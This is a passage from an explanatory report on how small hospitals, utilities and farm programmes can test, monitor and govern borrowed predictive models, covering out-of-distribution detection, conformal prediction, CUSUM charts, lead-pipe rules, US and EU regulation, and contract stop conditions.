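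The ensembles of Lehmann and colleagues helped somewhat under moderate cloud but left most of the calibration error. For one version of Prithvi, the ensemble did worse than a single model under the heaviest cloud. These ensembles were a weaker kind than the 2019 one because the five members of each shared one encoder and differed only in the small final classifier. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a classifier that gives a range of possible functions instead of one. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

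### Distance to the training data

A more direct method measures how far a new case lies from the cases the model learned from. Meyer and Pebesma developed theirs for environmental maps and call the result the area of applicability, the area where the model's tested error should hold on average. It works as follows:

1. Put every input on a common scale by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
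2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model.
3. Find the distance d from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index, DI = d / d̄.
5. Calculate the same index for the training cases, each time ignoring cases in the same cross-validation fold, and use a high value from that list as the cut-off.

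Suppose the city's model depends on a pipe's age (standard deviation 20 years, weight 2) and diameter (standard deviation 80 mm, weight 1). The nearest match to one of the small utility's pipes is a city pipe 15 years older and 40 mm wider. The weighted differences are 2 × 15/20 = 1.5 and 1 × 40/80 = 0.5, so the distance is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58. If the average distance between two city pipes is 2.7, the index is 1.58/2.7, or 0.59. This is above a cut-off of 0.25, so the pipe is outside the area of applicability. Age accounts for 90% of the squared distance.

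Meyer and Pebesma chose the cut-off using 972 simulated maps for which they knew the truth. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training cases' values, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, and the error outside was considerably higher. According to *waywiser* (2023), the published version of the method replaced this cut-off with the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that does the calculation. The calculation needs the source operator's inputs but no outcomes from the target, so a vendor that won't share its data could run it on the target operator's records.

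The choice of folds in the last step greatly affects both the accuracy figure and the area it applies to. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, point out that random folds give a high accuracy for a small area, because almost every training case has a close neighbour in another fold. Using whole regions as folds lowers the accuracy but widens the area it applies to. An operator should therefore use an accuracy figure only with a cut-off from the same kind of fold.

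Weighting inputs by importance keeps irrelevant ones from dominating the distance, but it can also hide unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative features raised the AUROC of a common distance detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image did badly on others. Choosing features well therefore requires knowing in advance which kinds of unfamiliar cases will appear. Importance weights are instead based on what mattered at the source. If nearly all the city's pipes are cast iron, material explains few of its breaks and gets a low weight, so a plastic pipe looks familiar.

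Distance also depends on which variables were recorded. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that if the inputs leave out something important, a new region can look close in the available inputs even though those inputs relate to the outcome differently there. Two towns with identical discharge records have a dissimilarity of zero, even if they differ in ways that nobody recorded.

### Density models

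Density models learn what ordinary records look like and flag those that seem improbable. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Training makes it accurate on records like those in the source data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar case. Normalising flows estimate each record's probability density directly.

In the 2020 tests, density models detected corrupted values and records from another database most reliably, but they too missed most of the unfamiliar patient groups. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the tests with 24 detectors and two intensive-care databases, one from a Boston hospital and one from many US hospitals. The table shows the results for the autoencoder. The table's last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

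| Training data | Unfamiliar patients | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Many hospitals | 0.998 | 99% |
| Many hospitals | Boston | 0.965 | 82% |
| Boston, heart unit | Boston, other units | 0.794 | 31% |
| Boston, over 70 | Boston, younger | 0.568 | 8% |
| Many hospitals, over 70 | Many hospitals, younger | 0.500 | 5% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting data very different from the training data looks almost solved, but detecting groups similar to it does not. The first conclusion may be too optimistic because the researchers prepared the two databases with different software and their inputs included how often staff took each measurement. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising how each database was made.

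Detecting that a record comes from another database is also of limited use, because the model may still work well there. In the 2020 study, records from the two databases barely overlapped, yet models trained on one predicted deaths in the other well. Patient groups closer to the training data posed more risk. When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data, the detectors did little better than chance at spotting them, and the AUROC for predicting death in that group was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general.

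No detector works best everywhere. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a normalising flow scored a perfect 1.00 in one case but 0.32, far worse than chance, on heart-unit patients. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of 14 medical image datasets, reports that the best detectors for everyday photographs are probably not the best for medical images. A vendor's claim that its detector leads a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on a hospital's records.

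### When every case comes from a new site

Most tests of detectors draw familiar cases from the same hospitals, users or regions as the training data, but at a target operator every case comes from a new source.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested eight detectors for tabular foundation models. A good detector should accept an ordinary case from a new user or region and reject a case whose true class is absent from the training data. The AUROC of all eight fell by 5 to 16 points when the ordinary cases came from new users and regions instead of familiar ones. In a dataset of hand gestures, the median confidence of the model TabPFN was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, but only 0.51 for known gestures by new people. The median for gestures of an unknown class was higher, at 0.76, so an alarm based on low confidence would have gone off mainly for known gestures by new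 people, which it should have accepted.

A vendor with records from several hospitals can simulate new sites by leaving out one hospital at a time, scoring its patients against the rest, and recording how unfamiliar ordinary patients from an unseen hospital look. A new hospital's patients should then trigger a flag only if they look more unfamiliar than that. Wu and colleagues used this approach to combine several distance measures with the model's confidence. Across 14 datasets, their detector's average AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new users and regions.

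The same reference helps to judge a whole site. If the share of flagged patients was between 6% and 15% at five left-out hospitals, a share of 40% at a sixth looks unusual, while 12% would be ordinary. With only five hospitals to compare, though, a sixth from the same pool has a one-in-six chance of having the highest share by luck alone. If all five are academic centres, they aren't a fair reference for a rural hospital.

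Some researchers instead calculate a distance between whole regions. *OT on the Map* (2026) includes world maps of this distance, and a user could predict from them that a model trained in the United States would transfer reliably to Canada and Australia. However, the US-trained crop classifier was less accurate in Canada than in South America. The distances depend on the data used to calculate them, so users shouldn't rely on distances based on one kind of image to decide where to use a model built for another.

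### Conformal prediction with few cases

Unlike these scores, conformal prediction guarantees an error rate, but it needs some local cases with known outcomes. Suppose the smallholder programme borrows a model that predicts maize yields, then harvests n randomly chosen fields to test it.

1. For each harvested field, calculate the size of the error, |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
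3. Take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the programme accepts (0.05 for a 95% interval).
4. Give every new field the range ŷ plus or minus that error.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the harvested fields and the new one is equally likely. The new field's error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is no larger than the kth smallest error among the harvested fields with probability at least k / (n + 1). This requires no other assumption about the model, so even a bad model's interval is valid, though very wide.

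With 19 fields, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the interval extends as far as the largest error. With 18 fields, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. Because there are just 18 errors, the only valid 95% interval is infinitely wide.

Nineteen is therefore the bare minimum. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage guarantee holds on average over all the samples the programme might have drawn. Coverage, the share of future fields whose true yield falls inside the predicted range, varies from sample to sample. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives its distribution, Beta(k, n − k + 1), a result that *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) credits to Vovk. With k = n = 19, the chance that the true coverage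 is below c is c¹⁹. Setting this to 0.05 gives c = 0.05^(1/19), or 0.854. One programme in twenty would therefore get "95%" intervals that contain the true yield less than about 85% of the time.

| Local cases | Error used | Coverage in the unluckiest 5% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | The largest | Below 85.4% |
| 59 | 57th of 59 | Below 89.7% |
| 100 | 96th of 100 | Below 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 951st of 1,000 | Below 93.8% |

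*A Gentle Introduction* considers about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes, but a small operator seldom has that many. With fewer cases, the programme can use wider intervals to be more certain of their coverage. If it harvests 59 fields and sets the interval width from the largest error, the chance that the true coverage is below 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

With 19 fields, the width of every interval depends on a single harvest, so one badly weighed sack changes them all. The fields must also be new. If the programme has already used 20 fields to correct the model's average, the errors on those fields will be smaller than on new ones, so the programme needs another 19.

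For yes-or-no outcomes and crop labels, the method returns a set of possible answers, such as "maize" or "maize or sorghum". The model can reasonably abstain when the set contains several labels. For rare outcomes, the method's guarantee can mislead because it holds only on average across all cases. If 5% of patients have the outcome, answering "no" for everybody is right 95% of the time but misses every patient who has it. The operator can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients with and without the outcome, which takes at least 19 of each. The rural hospital, with 37 readmissions a year, would need about six months to collect enough cases, and a site with 15 outcomes a year would need about 15 months.

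### Why calibration at the source doesn't carry over

Intervals that a vendor has calibrated on its own cases come with no guarantee at the target operator, because source and local cases are not exchangeable. Suppose a yield model's errors at the source are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 500 kg, so its 95% interval is ±980 kg. If local farmers use better seed and harvest on average 1,000 kg more than the model predicts, with the same spread, those intervals contain the true yield only 48% of the time.

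Weighted conformal prediction is meant to fix this by using the importance weights that adjust source test results to the local mix of cases. It makes the same two assumptions, covariate shift and source cases that resemble every kind of local case, so it would fail in the example of the better seed. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. When the small utility reweighted its 1,000 pipes to match the city's materials, they provided only as much information as 200 equally weighted pipes.

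Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that a method without local outcomes can guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every possible case only by giving nearly useless answers. In the worst case, its prediction sets must contain, on average, at least that share of all the labels. For a crop map with 13 classes and a 95% guarantee, that is an average of more than 12 labels per field.

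Doula offers a way round this when an operator changes instruments. If the old and new sensors observe the same things for a while, software can learn to translate old readings into new ones, so the old labelled cases can still be used. Doula then compares the model's uncertainty on translated and real new readings, and lowers the intervals' allowed miss rate by the gap plus a margin for chance. This works if the gap in uncertainty reflects the gap in true errors, which the operator can't check without labels. It also takes a lot of data. By Doula's formula, with a 95% target, the margin alone uses up the whole 5% allowance unless there are more than about 3,500 translated readings and as many real ones. A meter could supply those in weeks. The method can't be used between two hospitals, because they don't treat the same patients.

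Transferred intervals sometimes still reach their intended coverage. Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, calculated a survival time that each cancer patient should exceed with 90% probability, then applied the calibration unchanged to three outside groups of patients. Estimated coverage in those groups was between 0.96 and 1.01, about the same as with local calibration. (An estimate can exceed 1 because the method gives extra weight to some patients to make up for those whose follow-up ended early.) But good average coverage can evidently hide groups for whom the bound is badly wrong. When Hong divided the original patients by predicted risk and used a different estimator, estimated coverage was below 0.90 in all 15 groups and as low as 0.25 in one.

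### How many alarms to expect

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of unfamiliar cases, s the detector's sensitivity to them and c its specificity (the share of familiar cases that it leaves alone). Among n cases,

flags = n × [π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − c)].

With s and c both at 95%, 1,000 cases give the following.

| Unfamiliar cases | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
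|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 10% | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 40% | 410 | 380 | 93% |

If 2% of cases are unfamiliar, staff who check every flag will find nothing unusual in nearly three out of four, and may well stop checking. If 40% are unfamiliar, nearly every flag is right, but a small site can't review 410 of every thousand cases, and it makes sense to stop using the model there until someone has tested it.

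The rural hospital could handle its flags more easily than a large one. With 250 admissions a year, 2% of them unfamiliar, it would get about 17 flags, or one every three weeks. The real number of correct flags would probably be lower than in the table, since few detectors reach 95% sensitivity on cases that resemble the training data fairly closely. With the autoencoder's AUROC of 0.568 for younger patients in Boston, a detector that falsely flags 5% of familiar cases would catch about two of 20 unfamiliar ones.

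A correct flag also means only that the case is unusual, and the prediction may still be right. A small operator can't easily find out how often flagged predictions are right. If the software flags 5% of the rural hospital's 500 discharges in two years, that is 25 patients, of whom perhaps four are readmitted. The vendor has more data, so the hospital should ask how accurate the model was on flagged and unflagged cases at hospitals left out of its training. If the accuracy is similar for both, the warning is not worth showing.

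### Warning or withholding

A nurse can't act on a warning that reads only "Low confidence". A method that measures distance from the training data can identify which input is unusual, so the message can read "This pipe is 15 years newer than the closest pipe in the training data" or "This patient is younger than anyone in the training data". The utility can check an installation date in a minute, and the nurse can discount the score and judge the patient directly. Warnings about a whole site should go to whoever manages the model, since a nurse who sees the same message on every patient can't act on it.

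For an unfamiliar case, a model can show its prediction with a warning, or it can abstain and withhold the prediction. The usual rule is to abstain when the expected cost of a wrong prediction exceeds the cost of passing the case on. If a field visit costs a fifth as much as a wrong crop label, the programme should send someone to check whenever the chance of error is above 20%, which for a calibrated map means a confidence below 80%. An overconfident map would abstain far too rarely under this rule. For unfamiliar cases, the operator therefore needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, such as the dissimilarity index or a list of exclusions (no patients under 18, no pipes of unlisted material).

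Abstention helps only if someone can take the case. Abstaining on 10% of the rural hospital's patients would give the nurse about 25 extra reviews a year, which is feasible. For the crop programme, it would mean 1,000 field visits out of 10,000, but the programme may have staff for only 100. An operator with too few staff needs a fallback that takes no staff time, such as last year's crop or the regional average for a field, or past breaks for a pipe. A hospital with no specialist at night could fall back on a standard score based on vital signs.

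Without a fallback, an abstention can be treated as a "no" without anyone noticing. In a list sorted by predicted risk, a case with a blank score may drop to the bottom, below patients the model rated as safe. The software should list these cases separately, with a named person responsible for them and a deadline. It should also store the withheld score, so that the operator can later compare it with the outcome, and count abstentions by patient group or type of field. If most abstentions involve young adults or the smallest farms, those groups are getting the fallback instead of the model, and the operator should evaluate the fallback as carefully as the model.

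How staff respond to these messages is much less certain. The detector studies scored software against recorded data, with no nurse or engineer involved, so they can't show whether people would heed a warning, ignore it, or trust unflagged predictions too much. Youssef and colleagues' point that teams act differently on the same recommendation presumably applies to warnings too. A small operator could at least test this before launch by giving staff about 30 past cases with known outcomes, showing half the staff the warning and the other half only the score, and comparing their decisions. So few cases would not detect a small effect, but they would show whether anyone reads the message.

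## Monitoring the model and deciding who is responsible

A model that passed its local test can still fail a year later. The vendor may release a new version, the laboratory may change a unit, or the district nurse who kept readmissions down may retire. Saelmans and colleagues reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that 13% had been updated since launch. Most models therefore stay the same while the patients and their care change.

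### What to track

| Measure | How often to look | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (share missing, median, share out of range) | Weekly or monthly | A new form, unit, sensor or kind of case |
| Abstention rate | Monthly | More unfamiliar cases, or an input that stopped arriving |
| Overrides | Monthly | Staff have noticed errors, or have stopped trusting the score |
| O/E ratio | Quarterly and yearly | The probabilities no longer fit |
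| Model version | At every change | Earlier local tests may no longer apply |

The hospital can detect problems soonest by monitoring the model's inputs, because every case supplies some. Suppose 5% of the rural hospital's patients normally lack a certain blood test. In an ordinary month of about 20 patients, four or more would lack it by chance less than 2% of the time, so four missing tests are a good reason to call the laboratory. The abstention rate changes almost as quickly, and the hospital can monitor both without waiting for outcomes.

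An override is a decision that goes against the model, such as not calling a patient it flagged. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. A record of overrides doesn't prove that the reviewers were right, but without it nobody would know that they disagreed with the AI. An override rate near zero is also worth checking, because staff may be following the score without thinking.

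The software should store the model version, the inputs, the score and any local correction with every prediction. When a new version arrives, the hospital can run it on last year's patients and compare the results before any new outcomes come in. If the old version flagged 75 patients and the new one flags 110, the nurse will have 35 more calls a year to make.

### Counting outcomes at a small site

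The O/E ratio is much slower. Take a site where the model expects 15 events a year, or 3.75 a quarter, and suppose the site raises an alarm whenever a quarter has 8 or more. If events are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and with a true quarterly rate of λ the chance of an alarm is

P(N ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!, summed over j from 0 to 7.

| True rate | Events per quarter (λ) | Chance of an alarm in a quarter | Average wait for an alarm |
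|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 3.75 | 4% | 27 quarters |
| 50% higher | 5.6 | 21% | 5 quarters |
| Doubled | 7.5 | 48% | 2 quarters |

So in any one quarter the site is slightly more likely to miss a doubled rate than to catch it, and it still has about a 14% chance of a false alarm in a normal year. False alarms will be more common than that in practice, because a cold snap breaks many pipes at once and a flu season brings back many patients.

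Counting over a full year works better. Setting the alarm at 23 or more events gives a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 92% chance of detecting a doubled rate, but the result takes a year.

Overestimates of risk are even harder to detect. Even if the true rate has halved, a quarter with no events happens only 15% of the time, and it happens about 2% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. A borrowed model that overstates risk, as many do, can therefore go undetected at a small site for years.

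### Cumulative-sum charts

A quarterly count throws away what happened in earlier quarters. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess instead. It comes from comparing two explanations of the data: that events occur at the expected rate E, or at R times that rate. For a month with O events, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

O × ln R − (R − 1) × E.

Dividing by ln R turns this into O − k, where k = E × (R − 1) / ln R. The chart adds these up and never goes below zero:

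Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Oₜ − k).

Resetting at zero stops a long good spell from hiding a later bad one. To look for a doubled rate, a site sets R to 2, which makes k equal to 1.44 × E. With 1.25 expected events a month, k is 1.8, which the site could round up to 2 so that staff can keep the chart on paper.

Suppose the site raises an alarm when S reaches 4, and the next six months have 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1 events. S is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first five months, so the alarm comes in the fifth month. Each quarter has 7 events, so the quarterly rule would not have raised one.

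The chart's advantage over the long run is modest. With these settings it gives a false alarm about once in 12 years, compared with once in 6 or 7 for the quarterly rule. Both take about as long to detect a doubled rate, with the chart averaging a little under seven months and the quarterly rule a little over six. The chart makes better use of 15 events a year, but it can't provide as much information as 150 events would. When the mix of cases varies, the site should recalculate k each month from the model's own predictions. A second chart with the signs reversed can detect falling rates.

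### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

All of this assumes that outcomes show whether the predictions were right, which stops being true once the nurse starts calling flagged patients. In the earlier example, 150 of the hospital's 500 patients had a predicted risk of 20% or more, and 45 of those 150 were readmitted. If the calls prevent a third of those readmissions, the count falls to 30, and a model that correctly predicted 45 now has an O/E ratio of 0.67 among flagged patients.

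Recalibrating the model, the natural response, would do harm. Across all patients the total has fallen from 75 to 60, so the correction would lower every patient's predicted odds by roughly a quarter. A patient with a predicted risk of 24% would drop just below the threshold and get no call, although their risk without a call has not changed.

The effect can also hide a real failure. If care in the town deteriorates and the flagged patients' risk without a call rises by half, about 68 of them would be readmitted without the calls. The calls prevent a third of these readmissions, which leaves about 45, so the O/E ratio is 1.

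Outcomes give a cleaner signal for patients nobody acted on. The 350 unflagged patients had 30 readmissions in two years, or 15 a year, so the alarm rules above apply to them directly. But their outcomes can't show whether the model's high predictions are still right. To check those, the hospital would have to withhold the call from some flagged patients at random. A tenth of flagged patients is seven or eight a year, of whom about two would be readmitted, which is hardly enough data to justify denying anyone a call. If the nurse can't reach everyone anyway, the hospital could draw lots among patients with similar scores without reducing the number of calls, and a group of hospitals that did this could learn something from their combined results.

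The problem is more clear-cut for a utility, because once a pipe has been replaced, the utility can't find out whether it would have broken. It can at least have the crew examine the old pipe and record how corroded it was.

### Pooling small sites

Suppose eight similar sites pool their event counts. The model predicts 15 events a year at each site, or 30 a quarter across all eight, and the sites raise an alarm if the total for a quarter is 41 or more.

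| What has changed | One site's own alarm | Pooled alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 3% |
| Every site's rate is 50% higher | 21% | 74% |
| Every site's rate has doubled | 48% | Over 99% |
| One site's rate has doubled | 48% at that site | 12% |

Pooling therefore readily detects a fault that all the sites share, such as a bad software update, but often misses the failure that borrowed models are most prone to, which occurs when one site's local habits differ. Opposite errors also cancel. If four sites have 50% more events than predicted and four have 50% fewer, the pooled O/E ratio is 1 even though the model is badly wrong at all eight.

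The group should keep both kinds of chart. Eight separate charts have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false alarm each quarter, so someone needs time to investigate any alarms.

### Who does the work

| Task | Vendor | Large partner | Small operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Documents every input and outcome | Checks them against its members' records | Reports new forms, tests and sensors |
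| Testing | Tests each version on sites left out of training | Runs the local analysis | Records outcomes and checks random cases |
| Monitoring | Compares results across all its customers | Keeps the pooled and single-site charts | Watches inputs, abstentions and overrides |
| Response | Repairs the model or restores the old version | Investigates alarms | Decides whether to pause, and runs the fallback |

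The vendor has the most data but has a reason to prefer favorable results. The partner might be a university hospital, a regional network or an association of utilities. The small operator can't delegate the decision to pause the model, because it is responsible for the patients or the water, and its staff will often be the first to hear that local conditions have changed.

Many small hospitals have no such partner. The 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues found that independent hospitals seldom test models on local data, and it also found a gap in monitoring after launch. The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive models that did each check for all or most of their models.

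| Hospitals | Tested accuracy on local data | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than size for whether a hospital monitors its models. The gap in monitoring is 24 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, but 12 between the largest and smallest hospitals. This could be because one analyst at headquarters can serve ten hospitals, though system members probably differ from independent hospitals in other ways too, such as money and software. Another 18% of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone monitored their models.

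Independent hospitals also have less in-house expertise. After adjusting for other traits, Richwine and colleagues found in the 2025 survey that hospitals belonging to a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive models they had developed themselves.

Shared validation services could do for independents what headquarters does for system members, but few seem to be available. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked for help evaluating tools when the US Department of Health and Human Services requested comments on AI. Water utilities have a limited opportunity to get similar help, since researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency have been looking for communities to work with on models that find lead pipes.

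### A worked case: lead pipes in Massachusetts

A service line is the small pipe that joins a building to the water main. Many older ones are lead, but utilities often have no record of which. Federal rules give most utilities until the end of 2037 to identify every unknown line, and digging up each one is expensive, so a model that predicts the material from a building's age and location is attractive. Such a model is also easier to monitor than a readmission score, because predicting a pipe's material doesn't change it.

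MassDEP's *DWP Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), from the state's environmental regulator, has some of the strictest conditions on borrowed data anywhere in this field. A utility needs written approval before it starts. It must train, test and use the model on its own records and can't borrow data from another system at any point. It must hold out 20% of the lines with known materials for testing. The predicted chance of lead then determines each line's class:

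- At 80% or more, the utility must list the line as lead.
- At 15% or less, it may list the line as containing no lead or galvanised steel.
- In between, the line stays unknown.

If more than 5% of the predictions prove wrong, all the predicted lines are classified as unknown again. One passage makes this automatic, while another says only that the regulator may require it.

The cut-offs and the 5% limit can conflict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts 1,000 lines below the lower cut-off, with an average 6% chance of lead, and 50 lines above the upper cut-off, with an average 90% chance. It will be wrong on about 60 lines in the first group and 5 in the second, or 6.2% of the total. That exceeds the 5% limit, so the utility could lose the use of every prediction even though it followed the cut-offs exactly.

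The guidance also sets no minimum number of checks for the 5% limit, and it is unclear whether the percentage refers to all predicted lines or only to those someone has checked. If it refers only to checked lines, a utility that had checked 20 would lose all its predictions after two errors. A good model with a true error rate of 3% would fail that test 12% of the time, and a poor one with an error rate of 10% would pass 39% of the time.

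There is good reason to ban borrowed data. A wrong readmission score wastes a phone call, but if a lead pipe is listed as safe, a family may drink from it for years, because nobody will dig it up unless a later check happens to select it. Local history also matters a great deal, because towns banned lead at different times and their builders used different materials. MassDEP warns that even within one city, a model built on one neighbourhood's records may do badly in the others.

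The burden falls mainly on the smallest systems. A utility with fewer than 1,500 unknown lines must identify a random 20% of its lines before it predicts the rest, while one with 10,000 needs to identify only 370, or under 4%. In a town with 400 lines, eight of them lead, a sample of 80 will include at least one lead line about 84% of the time, but usually only one or two. That is far too few to train a model, yet even one normally rules out the simpler method, in which a utility that finds no lead in its sample may class the rest as lead-free. MassDEP itself describes a utility that can use neither method as being in "limbo". The other 16% of the time, the sample contains no lead, and the town may declare the remaining 320 lines lead-free when eight of them are lead.

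So the rule keeps out a bad borrowed model but does little to protect a small town from errors caused by its own small sample. A narrower ban might work better. The state could let utilities use a borrowed model to rank lines for digging, but forbid them to call a line lead-free on a borrowed prediction unless a random local sample supports it. When a ranking is wrong, the crew digs an unnecessary hole but sees the true material. MassDEP already allows separate models for individual neighbourhoods, which helps where records show that lead was confined to one part of town.

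Federal policy is more welcoming to predictive models. EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (August 2026) encourages utilities to use them, including AI, and states to allow them. It calls modelling a low-burden way to avoid costly digging. The document isn't binding, sets no cut-offs, leaves the confidence level and margin of error to each state, and doesn't address borrowed data. A utility in Massachusetts therefore still has to follow the state's rules.

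In one of the EPA's hypothetical examples, an operator with 23 years' experience has examined over 200 service lines and never found lead, and three colleagues report the same for about 300 more. With the state's consent, the utility relies on this local knowledge to list every line as lead-free, then inspects a random 20% to confirm it. The random inspection is essential because crews had dug up the lines that needed repairs, which may not represent the rest. Utilities that inspect lines before November 2027 to test a model may also be able to count those inspections towards the federal validation, so a small system would not have to pay twice.

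### What the law requires for health models

US federal rules will soon require less of health software developers. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how it would be monitored. A rule known as HTI-5 removes this "model card" requirement and ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), that duty included monitoring for drift. The old requirements still apply until HTI-5 takes effect, which GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists as 28 December 2026.

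The office behind the rule argued that clinicians seldom opened the cards and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the cards' real readers were the people who buy and oversee the software, and that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review. Losing the cards is a considerable setback for a small hospital. They never required anyone to test a model locally, but they gave the hospital something to compare its own patients with, which it had no other leverage to obtain. A hospital about to sign a contract should ask for a copy of the card now.

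The European Union is moving slowly towards more duties. Two requirements in its AI Act for "high-risk" systems are directly relevant to borrowed models. Developers must consider the setting where the system will be used when they choose their data. Organisations that use a system must monitor it, ensure that any input data they control are suitable, and suspend use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The Act doesn't require a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before launch.

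None of these duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date is for stand-alone systems, including emergency triage and safety components in water and electricity supply. The August 2028 date is for AI in regulated products, which under the Act as adopted in 2024 included many medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. European medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but manufacturers monitor all their customers together and, as with any pooled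 chart, can miss a failure at one of them.

### Stop and rollback conditions

On both sides of the Atlantic, therefore, a small operator that wants local testing and monitoring has to put them in the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that the contract require the 31 facts, supplied again with every update. The contract should also state what will make the operator pause the model, because a vendor and a busy manager can otherwise keep finding reasons to delay. The figures below suit a site with about 15 expected events a year and would need adjusting for other sites.

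| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Restore the previous version the same day |
| An important input is missing or in the wrong unit for more than a tenth of cases | Withhold scores for those cases, and pause the model if the fault lasts a week |
| Abstentions reach twice their usual rate for two months | Check inputs and recent cases, and pause if nobody finds the cause |
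| The CUSUM or quarterly alarm goes off | Check inputs and version, review each event and ask the vendor about other sites, all within 30 days |
| A second alarm within a year, or the whole interval for the O/E ratio lies outside the agreed limits | Stop using the probabilities until someone has corrected and retested them |
| More than 5% of at least 100 randomly checked crop or pipe labels are wrong | Return all unchecked labels to "unknown" |
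| The model contributes to one serious injury or a similar event | Pause at once, then investigate |

A single outcome alarm leads to an investigation but doesn't stop the model, because at a site this small the alarm may well be due to chance. Detecting a wrong unit or an unannounced version requires no statistics, so either one justifies immediate action.

To make a rollback possible, the vendor should keep the previous version available for at least a year, together with the local correction fitted to it, because a correction made for one version can make the next one's predictions worse. The vendor should also give 30 days' notice of any change, so that the operator can run both versions side by side in a short silent trial. The contract should suspend fees during a pause, let the operator keep its own copy of every stored prediction after the contract ends, and name one person on each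 side who can order a stop. The operator should practise the rollback once before launch, using the fallback rule for a day, to find out whether staff can work without the score.
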